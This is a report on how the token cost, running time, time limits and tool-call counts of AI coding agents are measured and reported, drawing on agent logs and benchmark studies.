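Cache reads are not always the largest cost. In Smékal's runs, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Smékal warns that this split depends on prices and on how well the cache works, but neither seems to explain the difference from TraceLab. The reported shares imply that Kimi K3's output cost about 50 times as much per token as cache reads, the same ratio as for Claude. In Smékal's runs, 96.3% of the input was read from the cache, compared with 95.7% in TraceLab.

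Output made up about 0.3% of the tokens in TraceLab, an eighth of the share in Smékal's runs. Smékal's tasks started from an empty history and took a median of 12 to 38 steps, and a third of the runs used maximum reasoning effort. In TraceLab, the median step loaded about 119,000 tokens from the cache. Output is therefore the main expense in short tasks at high effort, whereas long sessions are expensive mainly because the model rereads the context at each step. Trimming the context helps much more in a long session than in a short task.

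### What a benchmark and a log can each show

Bai and colleagues could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task because every model attempted the same tasks several times. They also knew which runs had succeeded. In a log of daily work such as TraceLab, tasks almost never repeat. If sessions with one model cost more, the developers may have chosen that model for their harder work. The log also has no test of whether a request succeeded, and outsiders can't judge success because the released version omits the text of messages and tool results to protect privacy.

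On the other hand, no benchmark of isolated problems could have produced the $178 sessions or shown how much a lunch break adds to the bill. For someone planning a team's budget, the distribution of real sessions is more useful than an average per benchmark task. But TraceLab records the habits of one research group, whose members build and study computer systems and collected the data from their own work. Zhu and colleagues warn that other organisations may differ. A company that maintains old business software should expect the same general pattern, with most of the cost in a few long sessions, but has no reason to expect a mean of $9.70.

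Spending is much higher inside the AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's researchers, reports that the heaviest users of coding agents spend up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, one researcher would match the cost of the entire TraceLab collection in less than two days. OpenAI provides this computing to its own staff and has good reasons to be generous with it, so the figure is a poor guide to what other employers would pay.

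Such figures also go out of date quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which is a doubling about every five weeks. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson valued the researchers' use at list prices and found similar growth in dollars.

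### Systems of several agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents with different roles. Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenomics*, studied ChatDev, an open-source system modelled on a software company, in which agents with roles such as programmer and tester exchange messages. Using GPT-5 for all the roles, they had it write 30 small programs from scratch, from a Fibonacci number generator to a chess game, and counted the tokens at each stage:

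| Stage | Average share of a task's tokens | Input as a share of the stage's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Coding | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Code completion (6 tasks only) | 26.8% | 47.7% |
| Code review | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Testing (12 tasks only) | 10.3% | 60.8% |
| Documentation | 20.1% | 80.2% |

The shares in the middle column add up to more than 100% because the averages for code completion and testing cover only the tasks that included them. Averaged over all 30 tasks, code completion's share is 5.4% and testing's is 4.1%, which brings the column's total to 100%.

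Writing the first version of the program used relatively few tokens. Most of the tokens went into review, in which the programmer and reviewer agents pass the full code back and forth and revise it. The paper suggests having a person check the code before review begins, to prevent loops that use many tokens.

Overall, 53.9% of the tokens were input, 24.4% were visible output and 21.6% were reasoning. The paper interprets the large share of input as a "communication tax", a term from earlier work for the tokens that agents use to pass context to each other. The evidence for this is weak. Input made up more than 99% of the tokens in TraceLab, where single agents do most of the work, so a high share of input does not require several agents. The study also didn't run a single agent on the same 30 tasks, a comparison that would show how dividing the work affects token use.

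Input accounts for an even smaller share of the cost than of the tokens. At GPT-5's list prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, including reasoning, input would make up only about 13% of the cost for the average mix, even without a cache discount. Efforts to make this system cheaper should therefore probably start with how much the agents write. The paper describes its results as preliminary because they come from one system and one model, with a single run per task.

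### Can a model forecast its own cost?

A forecast is useful only if it is available before most of the money is spent. Given the spread that Smékal measured, even a perfect forecast of a task's typical cost would be off by about a fifth or more for half of the runs.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the agents could estimate their own token use. Before a task, the agent could look through the project and run existing tests, but it was not allowed to write a fix. It then had to estimate input and output tokens separately for each phase. The prompt included one worked example, whose answer was about 1.27 million tokens. Each model made three estimates for each of the 500 problems.

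The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. For input tokens, which make up most of the volume, the best result was 0.38, from Kimi K2. All eight models' estimates were mostly too low, especially for input, and stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions of tokens.

The worked example might have pulled the estimates towards its own figure, so the team repeated the test without it. Only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. Their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, and their estimates were even further below the true values, so the example had evidently improved their estimates.

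Estimating can also be expensive. It cost more than twice as much as doing the task for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, about a third as much for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2. Estimates like GPT-5.2's might be useful as a rough warning that a task will be expensive, but they are too inaccurate for quoting a price to a customer.

### An eleven-cent trial run

Smékal estimated cost from a measured trial run instead of using the model's own estimate. The method uses four tasks to learn how cost varies with the description and the effort setting, for instance how much more a bare user story costs at maximum effort than a full description at low effort. It then runs a fifth task once, with the full description at low effort, which cost 11 cents on average. Multiplying the cost of that run by the ratios learned from the other four tasks gives an estimate for every other setting.

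For example, suppose the trial run costs 20 cents and, on the earlier tasks, another setting cost six times as much as the trial setting. The forecast for that setting is then $1.20. To cover the true cost in 90% of cases, the budget would have to be 1.9 times the forecast, or $2.28.

| Trial runs | Cost of the trials | Median error | Forecasts within 50% of the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | 25% |
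| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% |

The first trial run brings most of the improvement. Without one, the method can only predict that the new task will cost about as much as the other four, but median costs across the five tasks ranged from $0.11 to $1.16. Further trials help less, partly because changing the description affects some tasks much more than others, which the method doesn't account for.

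With one trial run, the correlation between predicted and actual costs of individual runs was 0.72. Smékal compares this with the 0.39 for self-forecasts, but the tests were quite different. The trial-run method was tested on five tasks with very different costs, so knowing roughly what each task costs is enough to predict much of the variation between runs. The self-forecasts were tested on 500 tasks.

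The more serious limitation is that the trial is a complete attempt at the task. On tasks this easy, the trial will usually solve the problem, so the user no longer needs a forecast. The method makes more sense for recurring work, such as a nightly job that an agent runs from the same instructions, or for deciding whether to repeat a failed low-effort attempt at a higher setting.

### Forecasts that change during the run

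*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecast that the harness can update after every model call. The forecast uses statistical models trained on past runs, so it needs no extra calls to a language model. The updates for one run take about 33 milliseconds of computing in total.

The method divides a run into segments of consecutive calls. For each segment, it predicts the number of calls, the growth of the context, and how many more tokens the calls use than they would if the context stayed at its starting length. When one segment follows another, each call in the second also takes in the context added during the first. The extra input is the number of calls in the second segment multiplied by the context growth in the first. In the 40-step example, the first ten calls add 20,000 tokens to the context and thirty calls follow, so the extra input is 600,000 tokens, a quarter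 of the run's total input.

The team trained and tested the method on 11,712 runs with six models and four sets of tasks, including SWE-bench Verified. They compared it with four other forecasting methods, one of which was the self-forecasts of Bai and colleagues. Before a task began, TokenCast's average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best other method in each setting, and it was less accurate than that method in 15 of 24 settings. Once calls had been completed, its error in predicting the remaining tokens was 27.8% smaller than the best other method's, and it was more accurate in every setting.

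For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, TokenCast's average prediction error fell from 144,000 tokens before the start to 80,000 during the run. Some of this improvement comes simply from having less of the run left to predict. But the rival methods had the same advantage, so TokenCast's lead must come from making better use of the earlier part of the run.

TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On tasks that the team had run repeatedly, the range given before the start contained it 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the models' own ranges. But TokenCast's initial range was about 750,000 tokens wide, too wide for many budgets. During the run, the range narrowed to about 380,000 tokens and contained the true value 91.2% of the time.

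The method needs training examples of the type of task it predicts. On an unfamiliar type, its error during the run was 47% larger than that of self-forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15% smaller than that of self-forecasts.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether such forecasts could save money by stopping runs that were heading over budget. They applied the stopping rule to 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs at seven budgets. On average, the runs used 21.3% fewer tokens under this rule than under a simple fixed limit, and the same proportion reached their recorded end. But a run can reach its end without solving the problem, and the test did not check the patches, so the rule could have saved tokens by stopping runs that would have succeeded and letting failures finish.

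## How is running time measured, and what does a time budget do?

*Wall-clock time* is the time between the start and end of a run, including any waiting. It can differ greatly between two runs with the same token counts because the provider's servers may be busy during one of them, the tests may run on a slower machine, or the user may take ten minutes to approve a command. The total is hard to interpret without using the timestamps in the logs to divide it into parts.

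### Waiting, generation and tools

Zhu and colleagues divided the time in their TraceLab sessions into waiting for the human, generation by the model and execution of tools:

| | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Human | Generation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 8.2 hours | 5.1 minutes | 206.5 hours | 92.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Request | 4.3 minutes | 38 seconds | 43.9 minutes | none | 41.0% | 59.8% |

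The 92.3% human share comes mostly from sessions that developers left open for hours or days. The median session has only one request, so it includes no waiting for the human. When the team capped each pause at an hour, the human share fell to 64.3%. Session length is therefore a poor measure of an agent's speed. Time per request is better because it runs from the user's message to the agent's final answer.

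The time shares for a request add up to 100.8%, which can happen because generation and tool execution sometimes overlap. If the harness starts one tool call while the model is still writing the next, those seconds count under both headings. The excess is small here, probably because most steps contain only one tool call. If a log simply added up the durations of the calls, an agent that ran two ten-minute test suites in parallel would be recorded as using 20 minutes of tool time in 10 minutes of elapsed time.

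The mean request time is nearly seven times the median because a few requests are extremely slow. The faster half of requests, which take 38 seconds or less, account for less than 8% of the total time. Tool time is even more concentrated, with calls lasting over a minute making up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. The median request spends 0.3 seconds on tools and 29 seconds on generation. A faster model would therefore speed up most requests, but slow builds and tests are the first place to look for ways to cut the total hours.

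Some recorded tool time is not spent running tools. Claude Code has one tool that asks the user a question and another that starts a subagent, so the time a person spends thinking or a second model spends generating text can count as tool execution. For most tool calls, Codex logs both the total duration and the part spent on execution. The difference came to 77.8 of 418.1 hours, nearly a fifth. Zhu and colleagues suspect that many of the longest gaps were spent waiting for permission to run a command.

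### Time to first token and decoding

Generation also has two parts. The *time to first token* covers the trip over the network, any queue at the provider and the processing of the input. *Decoding* then produces the output one token at a time. The logs don't record when the first token arrived, so Zhu and colleagues estimated the time to first token for Codex, whose logs count reasoning tokens separately. They measured how fast the visible text appeared after the reasoning ended and calculated how long the reasoning would have taken at that speed. They then subtracted this from the time between the input and the end of the reasoning to get their estimate.

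The median wait before output began was 3.1 seconds, followed by decoding at 61.3 tokens per second. At that speed, the 184 tokens of a median Codex step take 3.0 seconds, so about half of the generation time in a typical step passes before any output appears. An average request of 8.8 model calls would spend about 27 seconds waiting for output to begin. A harness that did the same work in fewer steps would therefore save time even if the model wrote just as much.

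Long contexts slow both parts down. As the input grew from about 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, the median decoding speed fell from about 74 to 55 tokens per second, and the median time to first token rose from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds. So the late steps of a run are slower as well as more expensive. However, both measurements varied widely at any given input length, and the estimate assumes that reasoning and visible text are generated at the same speed. If they aren't, the estimated time to first token will be wrong.

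For Claude, the team could calculate only a cruder speed, output tokens divided by the whole time from input to last output. The median was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. Part of Claude's lead may arise because its typical step produced more output, which spread the initial wait over more tokens.

### Taking the provider out of the measurement

A researcher who compares harnesses may not want the result to depend on how busy a provider was that day. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, measured two quantities instead of elapsed time. *CPU time* covers the harness's local work, such as running tests. *Normalised inference time* is an estimate of how long the model calls would have taken on a standard service. The team fitted a formula to 515,041 logged calls, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the standard:

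seconds per call = 1.457 + 0.00004266 × input tokens + 0.004999 × output tokens

For the 40-step example run, the formula gives a fixed 58 seconds, plus 101 seconds for the 2.36 million input tokens and 80 seconds for the 16,000 output tokens, or about four minutes in total. The formula accounted for 79% of the variation in time on calls that the team had held back for testing.

Normalised inference time removes the noise from the network and other customers' traffic, but it also removes real differences in speed between models. The formula implies about 200 output tokens per second, or 80 seconds for 16,000 tokens. At the median speed in the Codex logs, those tokens would take 261 seconds. The measure is a weighted token count expressed in seconds. It is a fair way to compare harnesses, but it is unsuitable for telling users how long they will wait.

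### Elapsed time and agent time

When several agents work at once, elapsed time differs from the agents' total working time. Suppose three agents work in parallel on parts of a program for 10, 25 and 5 minutes, and a fourth then reviews the result for 8 minutes. The reviewer waits for the slowest agent to finish, so the job takes 25 + 8 = 33 minutes of elapsed time. The four agents work for a total of 10 + 25 + 5 + 8 = 48 agent-minutes.

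The user waits 33 minutes, but the bill covers all 48 minutes of work because all four agents use tokens and computers. If a single agent would have needed 40 minutes for the same job, the team of four is faster but probably uses more computing. Making the five-minute agent twice as fast would save agent time but no elapsed time, because only the 25-minute agent and the reviewer determine when the job ends.

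A limit of 30 minutes per agent would not have stopped any agent in this example, although the whole job took more than 30 minutes. Under such a limit, the four agents could use up to 120 agent-minutes and 60 minutes of elapsed time. Adding seven agents to the parallel stage would raise the maximum agent time to 330 minutes and leave the maximum elapsed time at 60. If agents may start further agents, a limit per agent does not cap the total.

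A spending limit for the whole system requires a shared count of what the agents have spent, and the harness has to reserve the money for each call before it begins and return what is left over afterwards. If the agents only check the count before each call, they can exceed the limit. For example, if $1 remains and four agents check at the same moment, each can start a call that costs 80 cents, and the system spends $3.20.

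### How a harness enforces a limit

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to check it between calls. The harness described in *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026), a benchmark for computer chip design, compares tokens, time and tool calls with the budget before each model call and after each tool call. It doesn't interrupt a call in progress, so if an agent with a ten-minute limit starts a 15-minute simulation at 9 minutes 50 seconds, the agent stops at 24 minutes 50 seconds.

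The overshoot can be as large as one call. That is usually little money, since the last and most expensive step of the 40-step example costs about 7 cents. But it can be a lot of time, since some tool calls in TraceLab lasted hours. A harness can prevent this by giving each tool call a timeout no longer than the time remaining. A separate program can also stop the agent at the deadline, which keeps the limit exact but may leave a file half edited.

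A recorded time can exceed the limit even if the agent stopped in time. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two hours to find and exploit a security flaw in an Android application, and its longest record is 134.6 minutes. The team explains that records can exceed the budget when they also include setting up the test environment, replaying the exploit and shutting everything down.

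*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) times preparation, the agent's work and the final checks separately. An agent that runs out of time for its work fails the attempt. If preparation or checking takes too long, the benchmark records an infrastructure error instead of a failure by the agent. The time for the agent's work includes waiting for the simulated user, so a slow simulator could cause the agent to fail.

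Benchmarks also differ in how they treat unfinished work. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes for a data science problem, marks a run that exceeds the limit as a timeout even if it has produced a file to submit. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the harness stops the agent after five hours and scores whatever is in the output folder. The same agent could fail under the first rule and earn most of the points under the second, so readers need to know both the time limit and what happens when an agent reaches it.

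### Limits on time, steps, requests and dollars

| Limit on | What it controls | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | How much work fits in, which depends on servers and hardware |
| Steps | How often the loop repeats | The length of each model call and tool call |
| Model requests | How often the harness calls the provider | Tokens per call, and therefore cost |
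| Dollars | The bill | Elapsed time, and the number of steps that the money buys |

"Request" here means a call to the provider, not a user's task as in TraceLab. There can be more requests than steps, because a harness may repeat a call after an error or make an extra one to compact the history. A request limit may or may not count these extra calls. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) allowed each agent 100 main requests per task, plus two more in one kind of task for correcting the format of the answer.

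Step and request limits are the easiest to reproduce, because a slow server doesn't change how many calls an agent may make, but they don't equalise cost. Under the same 100-request limit, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort cost an average of 92 cents per repair task, 40 times the 2.3 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort.

A dollar limit has the opposite effect, since a cheaper model gets more attempts. Fan and colleagues limited the harness SWE-agent to $1 per problem, and with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini it made 181 model calls on average. After a price cut, the same dollar limit is more generous. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead charges agents for tokens, local tests and elapsed time from one pool of credits. Agents must therefore weigh one resource against another, but the result depends on the exchange rates that the designers chose.

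### Runs that reach the limit

If a 60-minute limit stops an agent that is still working, we know only that it needed more than 60 minutes. Statisticians call such a measurement *right-censored*. Leaving these runs out makes an agent look faster than it is.

Suppose five runs would need 10, 20, 30, 90 and 150 minutes, an average of 60. With a 60-minute limit, the last two never finish. Dropping them gives an average of 20 minutes, and recording them as 60 gives 36. The median is more robust. It stays at 30 minutes however long the slow runs would have taken, as long as the stopped runs stay in the list. If more than half of the runs reach the limit, even the median is unknown. A curve showing the share of runs finished by each point in time uses all the information without guesses about the stopped runs.

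The bias is worst for slow agents, because the time limit stops more of their runs. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had a mean time of 65.9 minutes, compared with 25.5 minutes for OpenCode with GPT-5.6 Sol. On one application, the two Opus runs averaged over 126 minutes, and no Opus run in the study exceeded 131.7, so both must have lasted more than two hours. The limit probably stopped them. If so, the 65.9-minute mean is too low and the real gap between the agents is wider. No GPT-5.6 Sol run lasted more than 63.3 minutes, so the limit did not lower its average.

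Dropping stopped runs also distorts success rates, because these runs tend to do badly. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the 3.8% of runs that reached the five-hour limit scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the others. Runs on the hardest tasks reached the limit most often, which explains part of the gap, but the gap also appears within each of the three difficulty levels. Shi and colleagues count runs that exhausted their budget and exclude only those interrupted by the infrastructure, which they run again.

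Failed runs are often slow even without a strict time limit. Fan and colleagues tested five harnesses with three models each on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and in 13 of the 15 combinations the failed attempts took longer than the successful ones. The largest gap was for SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini, at 658 seconds for failures and 167 for successes, though the second figure is an average of only five runs. Both exceptions used harnesses that follow a fixed sequence of stages, which gives an agent less opportunity to get stuck repeating steps. Very short runs can fail too. In Bhadra's repair tasks, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest median time, 8.8 seconds, and solved none of the eight, apparently because it stopped early.

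Researchers can use recorded runs to work out how agents would have scored under a shorter time limit. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on reasoning problems, rescored the same attempts at 17 lower time limits and counted a correct answer as a failure if it arrived too late. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the shorter limit, but an agent told it has only ten minutes may well skip some checks. The method also can't be used for limits longer than the original, because the log ends where the run was cut off.

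### How limits change scores

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, ran out of time. The proportion was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The researchers then raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original and found that most of the difference in accuracy between Codex and Terminus-2, two of the harnesses tested, came from the time limit. A reader of the standard scores could therefore mistake a slow harness for a less capable one.

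At the largest time budget, few timeouts remained except with some small models, so most of the remaining failures were on tasks that the agents could not do even with ample time. A longer deadline could therefore prevent at most the failures that end in a timeout.

A ranking can also change with the resource researchers limit. Fan and colleagues score each system by the average share of problems it solves across all budgets from zero to a maximum. With a maximum of two million tokens, the harness Agentless, running the model Qwen3-32B, came first with a score of 46.7. It also solved the most problems (48%). With a maximum of 30 minutes of CPU time, it fell to third place with 30.3, and AutoCodeRover, which solved 38% of problems with the same model, came first with 37.9. Agentless writes many candidate patches and runs tests on them, which uses few tokens but an average of 728 seconds of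 CPU time per problem, compared with 35 seconds for AutoCodeRover.

The CPU-time scores agree with the average times in the paper, but the inference-time scores don't. Successful Agentless runs averaged 151 seconds of inference. With a 30-minute maximum, that should give a score of about 44, but the paper reports 29.9. The CPU-time result is therefore more reliable evidence, although the lead in problems solved is only 24 to 19 and the models are now old.

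Limits on output can matter as much as limits on time. Bhadra first allowed seven models 4,096 output tokens for each of 60 chip-design tasks. GPT-5 returned no usable code on 22 of them. Eight days later, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, GPT-5 solved 43 tasks instead of 28 and moved from fifth place to first. Results for the four models that had never reached the smaller limit changed little. Bhadra had also improved the software that extracts code from the answers, and the providers might have updated their models, so the limit may not explain the whole change.

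### How hardware changes scores

Agents run their commands in a *container*, an isolated environment with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for one Claude model and one harness under six container settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a larger difference than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

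When resources were raised from the strict setting to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate barely changed because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Between three times the recommended amount and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with the standard library and need far less memory.

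The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing settings that don't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. The maintainers treat a change of resources as a new version of the benchmark and require everyone to rerun the agents. Poor settings had evidently lowered some earlier scores. In version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, and the largest score gains came from those with outdated software, unsuitable resources or faulty instructions.

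A generous limit makes the score a better measure of ability but a worse measure of efficiency. In the leaderboard runs for version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, a difference that can't be seen from the pass rate alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* explains that FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, allows 20 hours per task and publishes the average duration and cost beside the score. TML-Bench deliberately uses short limits because producing a quick first solution and improving one over time are different skills.

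### What to report with a time figure

Running times should be reported with a description of the hardware, including the processors and memory available to each run. Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed amount and the level at which the system stops the container, because two setups with the same nominal memory can differ in how strictly they enforce it. Zhang and colleagues fixed the software environment but not the host computers, so their times are better evidence of large differences between agents than of small ones.

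The report should name the provider's service tier, since providers charge less for slower processing and more for faster processing. It should also give the dates and times of the runs. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured the effect. They suggest spreading runs over several days and times.

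*Concurrency*, the number of runs in progress at once, can affect running time because runs on the same machine compete for its processors, and a provider may delay calls from a customer who sends too many. Fan and colleagues switched off parallel processing inside the harnesses they compared. This makes the times easier to compare, but longer than users would see with a harness designed to work in parallel.

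Readers also need to know when the clock started and stopped, what the limit was and how many runs reached it. A complete entry might read: "Median 22 minutes from first prompt to final answer, 50 tasks with five runs each; 60-minute limit, reached by 8% of runs and counted as failures; 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory per run, ten runs at a time; standard service tier, 1 to 5 December 2026." Researchers have to record these details during the runs, because a later replay uses stored responses and can't measure the original delays.

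## How are tool calls counted, and what do the counts show?

A log records each tool call as a single entry with the tool's name and arguments, but the amount of work in one call differs between harnesses. Some give the model separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. Others give it only a shell, the text interface for running commands, and the model can put a search, an edit and a test run into one command.

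Suppose a test fails because a file contains the misspelled setting `timeot`, and the user's request points out the misspelling. The same repair could produce any of these logs:

| Tools | Entries in the log | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | One script that finds the word, corrects it and runs the tests | 1 |
| Separate tools | Search; read the file; edit; run the tests | 4 |
| Separate tools, with a rejected edit and slow tests | Search; read the file; edit (rejected); edit again; start the tests; check on them; check again | 7 |

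All three runs end with the same patch. A researcher could also count six tool calls in the last log by leaving out the rejected edit, five by treating the two checks as part of the test run, or four by doing both.

Counting rules also need to cover parallel calls and subagents. Three tool calls made in one step count as three tool calls but one model call. If a subagent makes 20 tool calls, the main conversation contains only the call that started the subagent, while the whole run contains 21. The safest rule is to count every tool call requested by any model in the run, and to report failed calls, checks on running commands and subagent calls separately so that readers can subtract them.

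### The same model in three harnesses

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, ran GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses. It failed about a third of the problems in each, but the number of calls varied by more than a factor of two:

| Harness | Tool calls per task | Pipes per shell command | Tokens per shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 30.7 | 0.22 | 76 |
| OpenHands | 24.2 | 0.56 | 32 |
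| LiveSWEAgent (shell only) | 13.5 | 0.75 | 159 |

A pipe passes the output of one command to the next, so more pipes mean more work per call. If every part of a piped command counted as a call, SWE-agent and OpenHands would both come to about 34 or 35 calls and LiveSWEAgent to about 24. Commands that the model joined in other ways probably explain some of the remaining gap, since its shell commands were by far the longest in LiveSWEAgent.

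The harness affects tool-call counts differently for different models, so no fixed rate can convert counts from one harness to another. Switching from SWE-agent to the shell-only LiveSWEAgent more than halved the number of calls per task for one model but barely changed it for Qwen3-Coder-480B, which made 50.3 calls in SWE-agent and 50.6 in LiveSWEAgent.

### The usual measures

| Measure | How to compute it | What to decide first |
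|---|---|---|
| Calls per task | Divide all calls by the tasks attempted | Whether to include subagents and checks on running commands |
| Calls per step | Divide tool calls by model calls | Whether to include final steps, which have no tool call |
| Share by tool | Divide each tool's calls by all calls | How to classify shell commands |
| Failed calls | Count the calls that return an error | Whether a test command has failed when it reports failing tests |
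| Repeated calls | Count reads or edits of a file the agent has already read or edited | Whether to include rereading a file after a change |
| Time per tool | Add up the durations of each tool's calls | Whether to include waits for permission |

To compare the share of calls that go to each tool across harnesses, a researcher has to look inside the shell commands. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built around a numerical computing framework, sorts each harness's tools into five shared categories. Printing a file with the shell command `cat` counts as reading, like a call to a dedicated Read tool. Under this system, the Codex agents spent about half of their calls on reading and searching, while Claude 4.7's largest category was other shell commands.

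### What TraceLab's counts show

Zhu and colleagues counted 432,510 tool calls in the TraceLab sessions, 142,388 from Claude Code and 290,122 from Codex. The mean was 10.8 calls per request, but the median was two. At least a quarter of requests needed no calls, and the top 1% needed 113 or more. Claude Code averaged 1.01 calls per step and Codex 1.34, so parallel calls are fairly rare. Zhu and colleagues suggest getting agents to make more calls per step, because every additional step requires another model call.

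The logs contain 54 different tools for Claude Code and 31 for Codex, but agents rarely used most of them. In Claude Code, the top three tools (Bash, Read and Edit) made up over 80% of calls. In Codex, the top three made up 95% of calls. They were `exec_command` (runs a shell command), `write_stdin` (sends input to a running command or waits for it to finish) and `apply_patch` (edits files). A shell command can do almost anything, so the higher figure for Codex doesn't mean that its work was less varied.

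Many Codex tool calls wait for a command that is already running. Of about 253,000 Codex calls with complete timings, 61,000 (24%) were to `write_stdin`, and they took 315 of the 418 hours of tool time (75%). Most of those hours were probably spent on builds and tests that `exec_command` had started. A table of time per tool would therefore list the time under `write_stdin` rather than under the slow commands it was waiting for.

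Splitting a long command into several waits also affects the share of long calls. Calls over a minute made up 4% of all calls and 85% of tool time overall, but they took 92% of tool time in Claude Code and 61% in Codex. Part of this difference may be because a ten-minute test run is one long call in Claude Code and several shorter ones in Codex.

The total duration of Codex's calls exceeds the time spent executing them by 78 hours, nearly a fifth of the total. `exec_command` accounts for 64 of those hours, which make up about two thirds of that tool's total time. Across all timed calls, the median difference was only 0.13 seconds, but 1% of the differences were ten seconds or more. Execution time is therefore more useful for someone trying to speed up the tools, while total duration better measures how long the user waits.

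### Replacing searches with a map of the code

Agents make many calls just to find the right code. In *How Should Agents See Code?*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ready-made map of the project could replace some of them. A program indexed the project before each run, and the agent could query the index through extra tools. Four maps each covered one kind of information: how definitions are nested, which functions call each other, which files import each other, and what the documentation contains. A fifth, the hybrid map, combined all four.

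The team ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 on 732 tasks of four kinds, once without a map and once with each of the five. They counted built-in calls and map calls separately. The results for the hybrid map were:

| Task | Calls without map | Calls with map (built-in + map) | Tokens | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty file | 25.4 | 0.5 + 9.5 | −39% | +23% | 71.7% → 82.9% |
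| Repair a fault | 44.5 | 39.2 + 4.3 | −17% | −24% | 49.0% → 50.6% |
| Write a test that reproduces a fault | 33.4 | 28.6 + 3.8 | +12% | +19% | 44.7% → 47.8% |
| Repair a security flaw | 12.9 | 8.0 + 5.0 | −4% | +105% | 28.9% → 29.5% |

In the first row, success means that the right file was among the agent's ten best guesses.

The maps helped most when the main difficulty was finding the code. All five raised success on these tasks and cut tokens by 25% to 39%. On ordinary repairs, they cut tokens by 17% to 26%, but success stayed close to what it was without a map. The agent often found the right file and then wrote a wrong fix.

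Changes in the number of calls poorly predicted changes in tokens and running time. On ordinary repairs, total calls fell by 2% and tokens by 17%. On test writing, calls fell by 3% but tokens rose by 12%. On security repairs, total calls stayed the same and the runs took twice as long, but counting only built-in calls would have made it look as if the map saved 38% of the work.

Token use fell mainly because one map query can return code from several files, so the agent doesn't need to open them. But the agent can also query the map too much. In one case, a Linux bug report named the faulty file, and an agent without a map found it in a few steps. An agent with the documentation map kept exploring after it had found the file and used 27.7 times as many tokens.

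Built-in calls fell partly because the prompts told agents to use the maps, and on repair tasks the harness required one map query before the agent could read files. Each task ran only once per map, so small differences in success could be due to chance. The token and call figures exclude the work of building the maps.

### Loops and failed calls

A loop usually leaves a clear pattern of repeated calls in the log. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested different wordings of the same request on 24 coding tasks, across 4,644 runs. Prompts that demanded absolute certainty led agents to repeat checks after the tests had passed. In the most extreme loop, Kimi K2.6 reran a passing test suite six times.

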